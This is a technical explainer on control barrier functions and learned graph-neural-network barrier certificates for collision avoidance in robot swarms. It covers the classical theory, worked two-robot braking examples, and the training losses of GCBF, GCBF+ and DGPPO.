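# Learned graph barrier certificates for collision avoidance in large robot swarms

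## Barrier functions, robot swarms and what a certificate has to prove

A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state whose properties, if they hold everywhere, prove that the system never enters a dangerous state. In a robot swarm, a large team of ground vehicles or drones moving through a shared space, the dangerous states are collisions with other robots or with obstacles. Control engineers have written such functions by hand for teams of simple robots since about 2015, and more recently have trained neural networks to represent them. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained barrier functions together with a control policy on eight robots, then ran the policy in simulation on up to 1,024. Whether safety carries over from eight robots to a thousand depends on which properties of the function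 have been proved, and the classical theory specifies the properties that a proof must establish.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

In the simplest case, the state x of a robot is its position and velocity. The state of a team is the list of its members' states. A controller chooses a control u, here an acceleration, from those the motors can produce. If each robot is a disc of radius r, the *safe set* contains every team state in which any two centres are more than 2r apart.

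Being in the safe set at this moment guarantees rather little. Two robots a centimetre apart and rushing at each other have not collided yet, but no braking will save them. A proof needs a smaller set, a *control-invariant set*, from which some allowed control keeps the system inside for ever. A *control barrier function* (CBF) h marks out such a set by its sign. It is non-negative only on safe states, and at every state some allowed control satisfies the *barrier condition*

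dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give essentially this definition, though they use "safe set" for the set where h ≥ 0 and call the larger set "allowable".

The condition lets h fall, but only more and more slowly as h nears zero. With the simplest choice, α(h) = γh for some positive γ, the value at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−γt), so h stays positive if it starts positive. If h starts at 0.8 and γ = 1, h is still at least 0.29 after one second and 0.005 after five. For any other α, α(h) is still zero at the border, where h = 0, so the condition there becomes dh/dt ≥ 0 and h cannot be decreasing. Nagumo's theorem, from the 1940s, makes this precise. If h is smooth and its gradient does not vanish on the border, the set where h ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere on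 the border.

Nagumo's theorem concerns only the border. Some earlier barrier methods forbade h to fall anywhere, which would stop a robot from approaching a neighbour even from far away. The term α(h) is a compromise that lets h fall quickly when the robot is far from danger but only slowly when it is close. If noise pushes the system to a state with h < 0, then −α(h) is positive, so the condition forces h to rise again. In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of neural certificates, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) flip the sign of h, so their invariant set has h ≤ 0, but the argument is otherwise the same.

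### Two robots head-on

Two identical robots of radius r approach each other head-on, each able to brake or accelerate at up to u_max. The distance between their centres is d, and it shrinks at the closing speed v. The obvious candidate for a barrier function, h = d − 2r, fails because its rate of change is −v, which does not include the acceleration. When d is small and v is large, no control can satisfy the barrier condition.

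Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, start from the braking distance instead. If both robots brake fully, the closing speed falls at a rate of 2·u_max, and by the time it reaches zero the distance has shrunk by v²/(4·u_max). The robots keep their distance if d − v²/(4·u_max) ≥ 2r. Solving for v gives the largest permitted closing speed, and the barrier function is that speed minus the actual one:

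h = √(4·u_max·(d − 2r)) − v.

With u_max = 1 m/s², d = 0.5 m and 2r = 0.1 m, the permitted closing speed is √1.6, about 1.26 m/s. In a symmetric approach, each robot moves at 0.63 m/s and needs 0.63²/2 = 0.2 m to stop, so together they use exactly the 0.4 m of free space between them.

The barrier condition also holds. Differentiating h gives dh/dt = a − 2·u_max·v/√(4·u_max·(d − 2r)), where a is the rate at which the two robots together reduce the closing speed. Under full braking, a = 2·u_max and dh/dt = 2·u_max·h/√(4·u_max·(d − 2r)), which is never negative while h ≥ 0 and d > 2r. So an allowed control always exists, and the set h ≥ 0 is control-invariant for this one pair.

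The braking required depends on how close the pair is to the border. With α(h) = h and d fixed at 0.5 m, robots closing at 0.4 m/s are still allowed to speed up. At a closing speed of 0.8 m/s each has to brake at 0.4 m/s², at 1.0 m/s at 0.66 m/s², and at 1.26 m/s at the full 1 m/s². Wang and colleagues use α(h) = γh³, which changes when braking starts but does not affect the proof.

### From one pair to a team

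When robots meet at an angle, v is the part of their relative velocity along the line between their centres, because sideways motion does not change the distance between them at that instant. A team has one h for every pair of robots, and every h must stay non-negative.

A small optimisation problem turns these conditions into a controller. Each robot has a nominal controller, which steers it to its goal and ignores collisions; call its command û_i. The acceleration enters dh/dt linearly, so each barrier condition is a linear inequality in the controls, and the problem

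minimise Σ ‖u_i − û_i‖², subject to the barrier condition for every pair and the acceleration limits

is a quadratic program, which standard software solves in milliseconds. This is the CBF-QP. Where the nominal commands already satisfy all the conditions, the robots execute them unchanged. Otherwise they execute the nearest commands that do.

In the centralized version, one computer solves the program for all the robots. A team of N robots in the plane has 2N unknowns and one inequality for each of its N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 523,776 inequalities for 1,024 robots. Most of these don't affect the solution. Wang and colleagues prove that a robot can ignore every other robot beyond a certain distance, because a pair that far apart satisfies its condition whatever the two robots do. The speed and acceleration limits and γ determine this distance. For the robots in the worked example, with a top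 speed of 0.5 m/s and γ = 1, it is about 1.8 m.

The decentralized form splits each inequality between the two robots in proportion to their acceleration limits, or equally if the robots are alike. Each robot solves its own program with two unknowns. If both satisfy their shares, the original inequality is satisfied and the proof still holds. Each robot has to start avoiding earlier than it would under central coordination, and in a simulated position swap the decentralized team was noticeably slower in the crowded middle. But the decentralized program is faster to compute, taking 6.0 milliseconds per step on a laptop for 20 robots and 8.05 for 100, compared with 11.8 and 238.3 for the central one. A year earlier, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, had compared three ways of splitting the inequality between unlike robots,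 one of which works without the neighbour's acceleration limit.

In the 2017 experiments, these controllers ran on eight real wheeled robots, which swapped places in a confined space without the collisions their nominal controllers would have caused. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a remotely accessible testbed that filters users' commands through the same kind of certificate at more than 30 updates per second, and demonstrates it with ten small robots trading places. The proof assumes that the control reacts continuously. At 30 updates per second, two robots closing at 1.26 m/s get about 4 cm nearer between commands, so the safety distance must include a margin to allow for that.

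### Where hand-written barriers run out

Every pairwise condition can hold even when a collision is already unavoidable. Suppose three robots from the worked example are in a narrow corridor, spaced 0.5 m apart, with B at rest in the middle and A and C each heading towards it at 0.94 m/s. A and C are each closing on B at well under the permitted 1.26 m/s. They are 1 m from each other and closing at 1.88 m/s, just under the permitted 1.90 m/s, so every h is positive. But A and C each need 0.44 m to stop and have only 0.4 m, and B can make room for one only by moving towards the other.

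In such a state no control satisfies all the inequalities, so the quadratic program has no solution. Wang and colleagues add a braking mode, in which a robot whose program has no solution brakes fully until it stops. This is safe only with a stricter barrier, which requires that both robots in a pair can stop completely without touching and rules out the corridor state from the outset. In a two-robot simulation, the stricter barrier overrode the nominal controller for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ordinary one. Robots can also block one another permanently, which is safe but keeps them from completing their task. The 2017 paper resolves most of these deadlocks by nudging all robots in the same rotational direction, but it offers no remedy when the set of allowed controls leaves no room for a nudge.

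Dynamics are a harder obstacle. The braking-distance formula exists because the model robot is a *double integrator*, meaning that its control input directly sets its acceleration, in any direction and without delay. A drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so its equations of motion contain sines and cosines of the tilt angle. Before neural networks, the main automatic method for finding barriers was sum-of-squares programming, which turns the search for a polynomial h into a sequence of convex problems. It requires polynomial dynamics and, as Dawson and colleagues note, scales poorly with the number of state variables. The alternative is to design the barrier by hand, which they say takes a good deal of "intuition and luck".

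Actuator limits make the problem worse, because the control-invariant set shrinks in a way that depends on the dynamics. Ames and colleagues describe a general method that simulates a chosen evasive manoeuvre from the present state for all future time and sets h to the smallest clearance along the way. For two double integrators that brake fully, this gives d − 2r − v²/(4·u_max), which is zero exactly where the h of the worked example is zero. For most other robots, nobody has a closed formula. The controller would then have to simulate the manoeuvre and compute the gradient of the result numerically at every step, which takes more computation as the dimension of the state grows. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) instead shrinks the safe set through a series of intermediate sets until the limited controls can keep their intersection invariant.

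The number of robots is by itself the smallest of these problems. For double integrators, each robot's workload in the decentralized CBF-QP does not grow with the size of the team. The case for learning rests on the combination of complicated dynamics, limited motors and crowds in which three or more robots constrain one another at once. A single barrier over the joint state of the whole team could in principle represent all of this, but Qin and colleagues point out that its domain grows exponentially with the number of robots. It would also fit only one team size.

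### One network for any number of neighbours

The solution is to use a function of a *neighbourhood*, meaning a robot together with the robots and obstacle points within its sensing radius R. An ordinary neural network cannot represent such a function directly, because it takes an input of fixed length, and a robot may have two neighbours now and seven a second later. The function's value should also not depend on the order in which the neighbours are listed.

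A *graph neural network* (GNN) meets both requirements. Its graph has a node for each robot and obstacle point, and an edge to each robot from every neighbour it senses. To compute h for one robot, *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) first uses a small network to turn each neighbour's relative position, other relative quantities such as velocity, and node type into a list of numbers called a message. A second small network gives each message a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. A last network turns the weighted sum of the messages into a single number, the robot's value of h.

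The sum of the messages has the same length however many there are, and it does not depend on their order. All robots share the same small networks, so adding robots adds no parameters. A barrier function of this form is called a *graph control barrier function* (GCBF). A second GNN of the same design can serve as the control policy, so no central quadratic program has to be solved during operation. Since h depends on the whole neighbourhood, it can in principle be negative for B's situation in the corridor, which the three pairwise functions classify as safe.

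A network trained on eight robots will therefore run on a thousand, but that is no reason to expect its output to be correct. A robot in a dense crowd can have a neighbourhood unlike any in training, and the network will still return a value of h for it.

### Candidate and verified certificates

For a given h and a given control policy, a proof of safety has to show three things, which Qin and colleagues write down as the conditions for their decentralized barriers:

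1. h is negative at every collision state.
2. The barrier condition holds at every state where h ≥ 0.
3. The run starts at a state where h ≥ 0.

Each condition is necessary. The constant function h = 1 satisfies the barrier condition everywhere but is positive even when robots collide. The constant h = −1 is negative on all collisions and satisfies the barrier condition vacuously, but it is also negative at every possible starting state. The function d − 2r from the worked example has the right sign on collisions and at the start, but it violates the barrier condition once the robots are fast enough.

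In a swarm, the second item is by far the largest, because it has to hold for every robot in every neighbourhood that can arise with h ≥ 0. It is also stricter than the definition of a CBF, which requires only that a suitable control exists, leaving a quadratic program to find it. A learned policy computes its control directly, so the inequality has to hold for the control the policy outputs. The rate of change of one robot's h also depends on how its neighbours move, so the inequality involves their controls too. Qin and colleagues compare the barrier to a contract, because the proof covers a robot only while the others keep to the same conditions.

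A few lines of algebra were enough to check the conditions for the two double integrators, but a trained network cannot be checked this way. Training samples states, penalises violations of the conditions at those states, and adjusts the parameters until the penalty is small. Even a penalty of zero does not show that the conditions hold between the samples, and the gaps are large. A robot with eight neighbours in the plane has 32 relative coordinates, counting positions and velocities, so a grid with only ten values for each would have 10³² points.

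A function produced by such training is a *candidate certificate*, and Zhang and colleagues describe learning a "candidate GCBF". It becomes a *verified certificate* when a proof or an exhaustive computation shows that the conditions hold at every state in a specified set. Even then, the result applies only to the mathematical model of the robots. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) lists the transfer of theoretical guarantees to practice as an open challenge.

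Researchers do not always distinguish a learned certificate from a proven one. Dawson and colleagues write that neural networks learn "approximate certificate functions", but one paragraph later they list "provably safe" control of more than 1,000 agents among the method's successes. An approximate certificate does not prove safety until someone bounds its error. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single GCBF covers a team of any size, but their theorem assumes a function that meets the barrier condition everywhere, and training alone does not establish that a network does.

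## How a barrier and a control policy are trained together

The 2021 method of Qin and colleagues and its two graph-based successors, GCBF and GCBF+, penalise violations of the barrier conditions in nearly the same way. They differ mainly in which sampled states they count as safe and which controls they train the policy to imitate.

### One loss for two networks

Qin and colleagues train two networks at once, a barrier h and a control policy. The barrier part of their loss adds up three kinds of penalty:

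- max(0, γ − h) at each sampled starting state,
- max(0, γ + h) at each sampled collision state,
- max(0, γ − dh/dt − α(h)) at each sampled state where h ≥ 0.

Engineers call max(0, a) a hinge because it is flat up to a = 0 and then rises linearly. The first penalty is zero when h is at least γ at the start, the second when h is at most −γ in a collision, and the third when the barrier condition holds by a margin of at least γ. The margin γ is a small positive number. If it were zero, setting h = 0 everywhere would make all three penalties zero, even though that function can't distinguish safe states from collisions. With γ = 0.02, the value both later methods use, the same function incurs a penalty of 0.02 at every sampled start, collision and intermediate state.

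Only the third penalty involves the policy, because dh/dt depends on how the robots move. The optimiser can lower this penalty by changing the policy so that the robot brakes harder, or by changing h so that its value falls earlier and more gently along the same approach. The two are trained together so that the optimiser can make both changes. A barrier chosen in advance might require braking that the motors cannot deliver. If the policy is fixed first, it may collide from states where a better policy would not, and no barrier can then be positive at those states.

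Qin and colleagues estimate dh/dt from two consecutive simulation steps, as (h(t + Δt) − h(t))/Δt. This automatically includes the effect of the neighbours' motion between the steps, but the estimate becomes unreliable when the list of neighbours changes. Suppose another robot comes into sensing range between two steps 0.03 seconds apart, and h drops from 0.30 to 0.24 for that reason alone. The estimate is then −2 per second, although no robot has moved abruptly. In *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), which introduced GCBF, Zhang, Garg and Fan criticise Qin and colleagues' 2021 method for ignoring this effect.

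Nothing in the loss so far makes the robots move toward their goals. If they all start at rest, a policy that keeps them parked satisfies every barrier condition. Qin and colleagues therefore add a goal-reaching term, with weight 0.1, that penalises the difference between the policy's control and the nominal controller's.

The training samples come from simulated runs of the team. Most runs use the current policy, because data from an old policy would poorly represent the states the new one reaches. For example, a robot that brakes early ends up in different states from one that brakes late. About 5% of runs use random policies, which keep adding situations, including collisions, that a competent policy would stop producing.

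### Max pooling and its limits

The 2021 encoder is simpler than the attention network of GCBF+. It turns each neighbour's relative state into a list of numbers, using the same weights for every neighbour, then keeps the largest number in each position, an operation called *max pooling*. For example, three neighbours with the lists (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4) give (0.7, 0.9), whatever their order. Like the attention network, the encoder accepts any number of neighbours.

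A fourth neighbour with the list (0.3, 0.3) would not change the result in this example, because neither of its numbers is the largest in its position. Real lists are much longer, and different positions can respond to different directions, so less information is lost than with two numbers. But a neighbour still affects the result only through the positions where its number is larger than all the others.

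The released code may be more restricted than this. Zhang and colleagues, who rebuilt the method from its official implementation as a baseline for GCBF, describe it as learning a barrier for each pair of robots and using the smallest value as the robot's own. A minimum over pairs has the same corridor problem. It can be negative for the three robots in the corridor only if the barrier for one of the pairs is negative, and that pair would then keep an unnecessary distance even when there is no third robot.

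They also criticize the 2021 encoder for not distinguishing robots from obstacles. Unlike a wall, an oncoming robot can be expected to give way. A network that cannot tell them apart must either treat everything as a wall, which is overcautious, or risk treating a wall as something that will move aside.

### Robots and obstacle points in one graph

GCBF distinguishes robots from obstacles in the input graph. Each robot carries a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface along evenly spaced rays, 32 in the experiments with ground vehicles. Every point where a ray hits something becomes a node of type 1, while robots are nodes of type 0. An edge runs to each robot from every robot and hit point within its sensing radius. The robot needs no map or description of the obstacles' shapes, since the graph represents a wall only by the points where rays hit it.

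Each edge holds the relative position of the two nodes and any other relative quantities the dynamics require, which for double integrators must include velocity. Zhang and colleagues require the time derivative of the edge data to contain the robot's own control, because otherwise the control could not affect dh/dt. A network that received only positions would have the same defect as the hand-written candidate d − 2r. In GCBF+, an obstacle's hit points have zeros in place of a velocity, so at any one instant the network cannot distinguish a moving obstacle from a stationary one in the same place.

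Attention replaces max pooling, with the same kind of weighted messages as in GCBF+. If q_ij is the message to robot i from neighbour j, the formulas are

w_ij = exp(ψ₂(q_ij)) / Σ_k exp(ψ₂(q_ik)),

h_i = ψ₄( Σ_j w_ij · ψ₃(q_ij) ),

where ψ₂, ψ₃ and ψ₄ are small networks. The first line is the *softmax* function, which turns scores of 2, 0 and −3, for example, into weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006.

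The weights also ensure that h barely changes when a robot enters or leaves the sensing range. The network learns to give high weights to near nodes and low weights to nodes at the edge of the range, although the loss has no term for this. For GCBF+, Zhang and colleagues plotted the weights from many runs with a sensing radius of 0.5, and they approach zero as the distance approaches 0.5.

Because softmax weights add up to 1, a robot's only neighbour gets a weight of 1 however far away it is. GCBF+ adds the robot's goal to the graph as a third type of node so that the policy can steer to different destinations. As a side effect, a single distant neighbour can have a weight near zero, and the goal gets the rest.

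The GCBF loss has the same barrier penalties as before, except that it now requires h to be positive in all states labelled safe, rather than only in starting states, and applies the barrier condition to those same states. The imitation term still uses the nominal controller as its reference. It has a weight between 0.0001 and 0.05, depending on the robot model, compared with 1 for each sign condition and 0.2 or 0.5 for the barrier condition. The policy network outputs only a correction, which the robot adds to the nominal control, so the network does not have to learn how to reach a goal from scratch.

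Data collection starts with the nominal controller alone, because an untrained policy would produce poor data. The probability of using the nominal controller falls linearly to zero during training as the learned policy takes over, so by the end the samples should resemble what the robots will encounter in operation. Zhang and colleagues trained on 16 robots without obstacles, and for the obstacle experiments on 64 robots with 16 point-sized obstacles. Training took 500,000 optimisation steps, or about an hour on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

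In *Learning Control Admissibility Models with Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Agent Navigation*, Yu, Yu and Gao (2022) use a related graph design, but train the network to predict which actions are admissible rather than to recommend a single control. These predictions can be combined at run time for any number of robots, and the controller samples actions to find one in the admissible set. Unlike GCBF, their method needs no model of the dynamics for training. However, Zhang and colleagues object that the admissible set can be empty, in which case the controller finds no action by sampling.

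### Switching and correcting at run time

In both earlier methods, the barrier network stays in use after training. In GCBF, each robot uses it at every step to check whether its nominal control would satisfy the learned barrier condition. If so, the robot executes the nominal control, and otherwise it switches to the learned policy. The switching is meant to limit unnecessary caution by letting the robot head straight for its goal whenever doing so satisfies the condition. However, according to Zhang and colleagues, it led to "undesirable behavior and deadlocks in certain situations".

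The learned policy may itself violate the barrier condition, for instance in a crowd unlike any in training. Qin and colleagues introduced a correction for such cases, and GCBF adopts a version of it. The robot computes the violation

δ = max(0, γ − dh/dt − α(h))

for the control it is about to execute. If δ is positive, it changes the control by gradient descent, a small step at a time in the direction that reduces δ fastest, until δ is zero or a fixed number of steps is over.

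Suppose h = 0.05, γ = 0.02 and α(h) = h. The condition then requires dh/dt to be at least −0.03. If the policy's control gives −0.10, the shortfall δ is 0.07. If each extra m/s² of braking raises dh/dt by 0.2, the robot needs 0.35 m/s² more. With a step size of 0.3, each iteration adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 m/s², so six iterations are enough. A step size of 30 would add 6 m/s² in one iteration. Zhang and colleagues found that safety suffered when the step size was too large, while with 0.3 the correction raised the safety rate for 64 robots from 0.977 to 0.984.

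The correction relies on the learned h, so if h is wrongly high in an unfamiliar crowd, δ is zero and the control stays unchanged. The correction may also require more braking than the motors can provide. And dh/dt depends on the neighbours' controls, which the robot cannot sense, so the robots have to send each other their planned controls. When one robot corrects its control, its neighbours' dh/dt changes and they may have to correct theirs, so each step can take several rounds of messages. For these reasons, the GCBF+ experiments use the older GCBF without the correction as a baseline, which matters when comparing the two methods' success rates.

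### Why the earlier losses could not reach zero

The earlier methods could not achieve a perfect score, even with unlimited data and arbitrarily large networks, because their losses included conditions that no barrier and policy could satisfy together.

One conflict is between the barrier condition and imitation of the nominal controller. In the worked example, two double integrators are 0.5 m apart and closing at 1.0 m/s, and the hand-written barrier requires each to brake at 0.66 m/s². If the nominal controller would keep their speeds constant, a policy that brakes as required differs from it by 0.66, which adds 0.033 to the loss at an imitation weight of 0.05. A policy that copies the nominal controller has no imitation loss but violates the barrier condition. The total loss is positive either way, and the imitation weight determines whether training favors the barrier condition or imitation.

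Zhang and colleagues illustrate this on their project page with a robot that has to pass an obstacle. The trained robot is safe but fails to reach its goal when the imitation weight is small, and it behaves unsafely when the weight is large. With a carefully tuned weight in between, the robot is safe and reaches its goal, though its controls still differ visibly from the nominal ones and the loss stays above zero.

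The labels contain a less obvious conflict because they don't depend on speed. GCBF labels a state unsafe if two robots are less than 2r apart and safe if they are more than 4r apart, and leaves states in between unlabelled. For r = 0.05 m, these distances are 0.1 m and 0.2 m. Two robots that are 0.25 m apart and closing at 1 m/s, each able to brake at up to 1 m/s², need 0.25 m to stop. They have only 0.15 m before they are 0.1 m apart, so they will collide whatever they do. The state is still labelled safe, and the loss penalizes any h below 0.02 there.

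No function can satisfy these conditions. With γ = 0.02 and α = 1, the barrier condition with its margin is dh/dt ≥ 0.02 − h. If h starts at 0.02 or more and this condition holds along the whole trajectory, h can never drop below 0.02. But the robots do collide, and the loss requires h ≤ −0.02 in the collision. Zhang and colleagues state more generally that if the set of states labelled safe is not control-invariant, no valid barrier function is positive on all of it. They say the 2021 method has the same problem.

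The gap between 2r and 4r was meant to cover such cases, but a fixed gap works only up to a certain speed. Robots with this braking power and 0.1 m of free space can stop from a closing speed of at most 0.63 m/s. At twice that speed, they would need four times the space. Robots whose velocity is controlled directly have no braking distance, so the simple labels are correct for them.

### Imitating a central program

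GCBF+ removes the first conflict by giving the policy a different control to imitate. At each training step, it solves a CBF-QP for the whole team to find the safe controls closest to the nominal ones. The current barrier network, applied to each robot's neighbourhood, replaces the hand-written pairwise barriers, so the program has one inequality per robot instead of one per pair. For eight robots, that means 8 inequalities instead of 28. The program is quadratic only if the controls enter the equations of motion linearly, which the 2023 paper did not need to assume.

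The loss then penalises the distance between the policy's control and the program's solution, with a weight between 0.00001 and 0.001. In the head-on example, the program's solution is for both robots to brake at 0.66 m/s², so a policy that does this satisfies the barrier condition and matches its target exactly. The two penalties no longer conflict, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the total loss can converge to zero. They also report that the result depends much less on the imitation weight.

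Early in training, the barrier network is poor, and there may be no set of controls that satisfies all the inequalities. The program therefore includes a heavily penalized slack variable that allows violations, so it always has a solution. Once the barrier penalties are zero on the sampled states, the program can be solved there without slack. The target controls change throughout training because each update of h changes the program that produces them.

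Under the published formulas, the penalty does not quite reach zero, because the program requires dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 while the loss requires dh/dt + α(h) ≥ γ. Where the program brakes no more than necessary, its solution meets the first condition with equality and falls short of the second by γ, which is 0.02. A policy that copies the solution exactly therefore still incurs a penalty of 0.004 per sample with the published weight. Using γ instead of zero in the program's constraint would remove this penalty. It is small compared with the earlier conflict, and it does not grow when the nominal controller departs further from what the barrier requires.

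### One penalty worked through

With the published settings, which are the same for all five robot models in the experiments, the barrier loss for one robot is the sum of

- 0.2 · max(0, 0.02 − dh/dt − h) at every sampled state,
- max(0, 0.02 − h) at every state labelled control-invariant,
- max(0, 0.02 + h) at every state labelled unsafe.

Suppose h falls from 0.05 to 0.04 in one step of 0.03 seconds. The estimated rate of change is −0.01/0.03, or about −0.33 per second. The violation is 0.02 + 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.30, which is multiplied by the weight of 0.2 to give a penalty of about 0.06. To avoid any penalty, h could fall by at most 0.0009, to 0.0491, and the actual fall is about eleven times that limit.

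The short time step makes this term very sensitive to small changes in h. If h after the step were 0.001 higher, the violation would shrink by 0.001/0.03 = 0.033, and the penalty by 0.0067. The same change at a state that violates a sign condition alters its penalty by only 0.001. This sensitivity may be one reason for the weight of 0.2, though Zhang and colleagues do not explain their choice.

The optimiser backpropagates the penalty through the simulation. The value of h after the step depends on the new positions and velocities, which depend on the controls of the robot and all its neighbours. The penalty for one robot therefore changes both the barrier network and the policy, and the policy's gradient includes terms from the neighbours' controls. If robot A was holding its course while robot B closed in on it, the gradient reaches B's control as well as A's. All robots share one policy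 network, so both contributions update the same parameters.

The first penalty applies at every sampled state, including those where h is negative, whereas the 2021 loss applied it only where h ≥ 0. GCBF+ therefore also trains the policy to recover when h is negative. At h = −0.1, for example, the condition requires h to rise by at least 0.12 per second.

### Labels from simulated futures

The second conflict came from labelling states as safe when a collision was already unavoidable. For most robots nobody can compute the exact control-invariant set, so GCBF+ approximates it by simulation. It runs the current policy and labels each state by what happens next:

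- If the robot is in a collision now, the state is unsafe.
- If it is safe now and for the next T steps, the state counts as control-invariant.
- Otherwise the state stays unlabelled.

T is 32 for every robot model except the one controlled directly by velocity, where it is 1. With T = 32, suppose a robot first collides at step 100 of a run. Steps 0 to 67 count as control-invariant because each is followed by at least 32 collision-free steps. Steps 68 to 99 remain unlabelled, and step 100 is unsafe.

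Leaving some states unlabelled allows a function to satisfy every term, which was impossible under the old labels. A run might start with the two robots described earlier, 0.25 m apart and unable to stop in time. That state is no longer labelled "safe", so h may be negative there. The barrier condition requires a negative h to rise towards 0.02, but only gradually. If the robots collided after 0.96 seconds, the full 32 steps, h could start at about −0.085, rise as required and still be −0.02 at impact. If they collided sooner, h could start closer to zero.

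In the run that collides at step 100, by contrast, some penalty has to be positive. The loss requires h ≥ 0.02 at step 67, and the barrier condition would then keep h above 0.02 until the collision, where h must be negative. A better policy can often resolve this contradiction. If the robot could still have avoided the collision at step 67, the penalty moves the policy towards controls that avoid it, and future runs from the same state no longer end in a collision. If it could not, the state was wrongly labelled safe, and the conflict is of the kind described earlier.

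Wrong labels of this sort remain possible because T is finite. Thirty-two steps of 0.03 seconds last 0.96 seconds, which is enough for a complete braking manoeuvre in the worked example, where double integrators with a top speed of 0.5 m/s and a braking limit of 1 m/s² stop within half a second. It may not be enough to catch a collision that happens two seconds later, after robots in a crowd have slowly closed in on each other. As T grows, the approximation approaches the exact set for the policy in use, but the simulation takes more computation.

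Failing to label a state as control-invariant when it is does less harm than the opposite error. An untrained policy will crash from many states that a good one would survive. GCBF+ leaves those states unlabelled rather than marking them unsafe, so the loss never forces h to be negative there. As the policy improves, more of them qualify as control-invariant, and the region where h has to be positive grows.

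### Central training, local execution

A training cycle of GCBF+ puts these pieces together:

1. Simulate the team from random starts under the current policy.
2. Label the states of each robot by what happened in the following T steps.
3. Solve the central quadratic program with the current h to get the controls to imitate.
4. Compute the barrier and imitation penalties, and update both networks.

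Zhang and colleagues train on eight robots and eight obstacles, in a square of side 4 for ground vehicles or a cube of side 2 for drones, with a sensing radius of 0.5. Training takes 1,000 optimisation steps and about three hours on a computer like the one used for GCBF. Robots placed at random in the square start with an average of only about 0.3 other robots within range, so the training data show robots with many neighbours mainly when several routes cross.

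The training program has access to the states of all eight robots, the controls they choose, the equations of motion and the solution of the central quadratic program. In operation, a robot's policy receives only the robot's own state and goal, the relative states of the robots within its sensing radius, and its own LiDAR points. No robot needs its neighbours' controls or solves a quadratic program. Each robot carries its own 1.5-megabyte copy of the policy.

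The policy uses only local information, but a robot's own sensors cannot always supply all of it. For most robot models, the policy needs the neighbours' velocities, and a laser scanner measures relative position well but not velocity. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of GCBF. In practice, the robots would have to broadcast their velocities or get them from an external tracking system.

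The difference in information also limits how well the policy can imitate its target. The central program can make robot A's controls depend on a robot that A cannot sense. If B has to swerve around C and moves towards A as a result, the best solution may have A make room even though C is out of A's range. Two team states that look the same to A can then have different targets for A, and a local policy can match at most one of them. Such chains are probably uncommon in these sparse training scenes, but they would be much more frequent in a crowd of a thousand robots.

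The robots share a policy instead of communicating. During training, every neighbour whose motion entered dh/dt ran the same network, so the barrier condition was fitted to neighbours that react as that network does. In operation, the condition applies only if the neighbours also run that network. Qin and colleagues describe this requirement as a contract, and GCBF+ builds it into the training data. The condition does not cover a robot with different software or a person carrying an obstacle through the swarm.

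At run time, GCBF+ also drops the switching, the correction and the barrier network, and the robots execute the policy's output directly. This saves computation and removes the rounds of messages. It also suits robots with limited motors, since the correction could require controls that the motors cannot produce. But h then affects safety only through what the policy learned from it. If the policy violates the barrier condition in an unfamiliar crowd, no second mechanism detects the violation and changes the control.

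## Graph barriers combined with reinforcement learning, symmetry and task planning

GCBF+ training requires the robots' equations of motion and a nominal controller. Both are easy to get for a vehicle driving to a point. But if three robots have to push a box to a goal from the inside, the contact forces are hard to write down and there is no ready-made controller.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) remove both requirements in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*. Their method, DGPPO, uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error in a simulator. Its learning algorithm is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

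### A barrier from the worst moment of a run

DGPPO works in discrete time steps. If safe states have h ≥ 0 (the paper uses the opposite sign), its barrier condition is

h(next) − h(now) + α(h(now)) ≥ 0, with α(r) < r for every positive r.

With the published choice α(h) = 0.3h, a positive h keeps at least 70% of its value in each step. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the factor 0.3. With a factor of 0, h cannot fall at all, and the robots became overcautious. With a factor of 1.2, h can drop from 0.1 to −0.02 in a single step, and the policy was unsafe. The choice of factor between 0 and 1 made little difference.

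DGPPO sets h to the smallest clearance that the robot will have from now on if the team follows its current policy. Suppose the two robots from the worked example are 0.5 m apart, with 0.4 m of free space, and closing at 1.0 m/s. If the policy is to brake fully, they need 0.25 m to stop, which leaves 0.15 m of clearance, so h = 0.15. It stays at 0.15 while they brake, because the clearance is smallest when they stop. If the policy lets them coast, they collide, so h is negative from the start.

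This function h is a barrier because it never falls while the team follows the policy. The smallest clearance from now on is the lesser of the present clearance and the smallest clearance from the next step on, so h(now) can't exceed h(next). This is true of any policy, though a bad one makes the set h ≥ 0 small. The idea is close to the simulated evasive manoeuvre that Ames and colleagues describe, except that a network learns the result in advance.

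The barrier h of the current policy then limits how the policy may change. The next policy can take a more direct route to the goal as long as h falls by at most 30% per step. The algorithm then learns a new h for the new policy and repeats the process.

The function h can be learned without equations of motion, by fitting a network to the clearances that occurred in simulated runs. But the proof applies to the exact function, which the network only approximates. The network also receives information only about the robot's neighbourhood, although future clearance can depend on a robot outside it. Zhang and colleagues assume that local observations are enough. In their simulations with double integrators, robots sense each other at a distance of 0.5 and may reach a speed of 10. With a radius of 0.05 and a braking limit of 1, two robots approaching head-on can stop in time only if their closing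 speed is at most about 1.26 when they first sense each other. At higher speeds, the collision is unavoidable before either robot appears in the other's graph.

### The barrier condition for a random policy

Without equations of motion, the optimiser cannot compute how a small change in the control would change h. DGPPO's policy therefore samples controls from a learned distribution, and training makes the controls that led to violations less likely.

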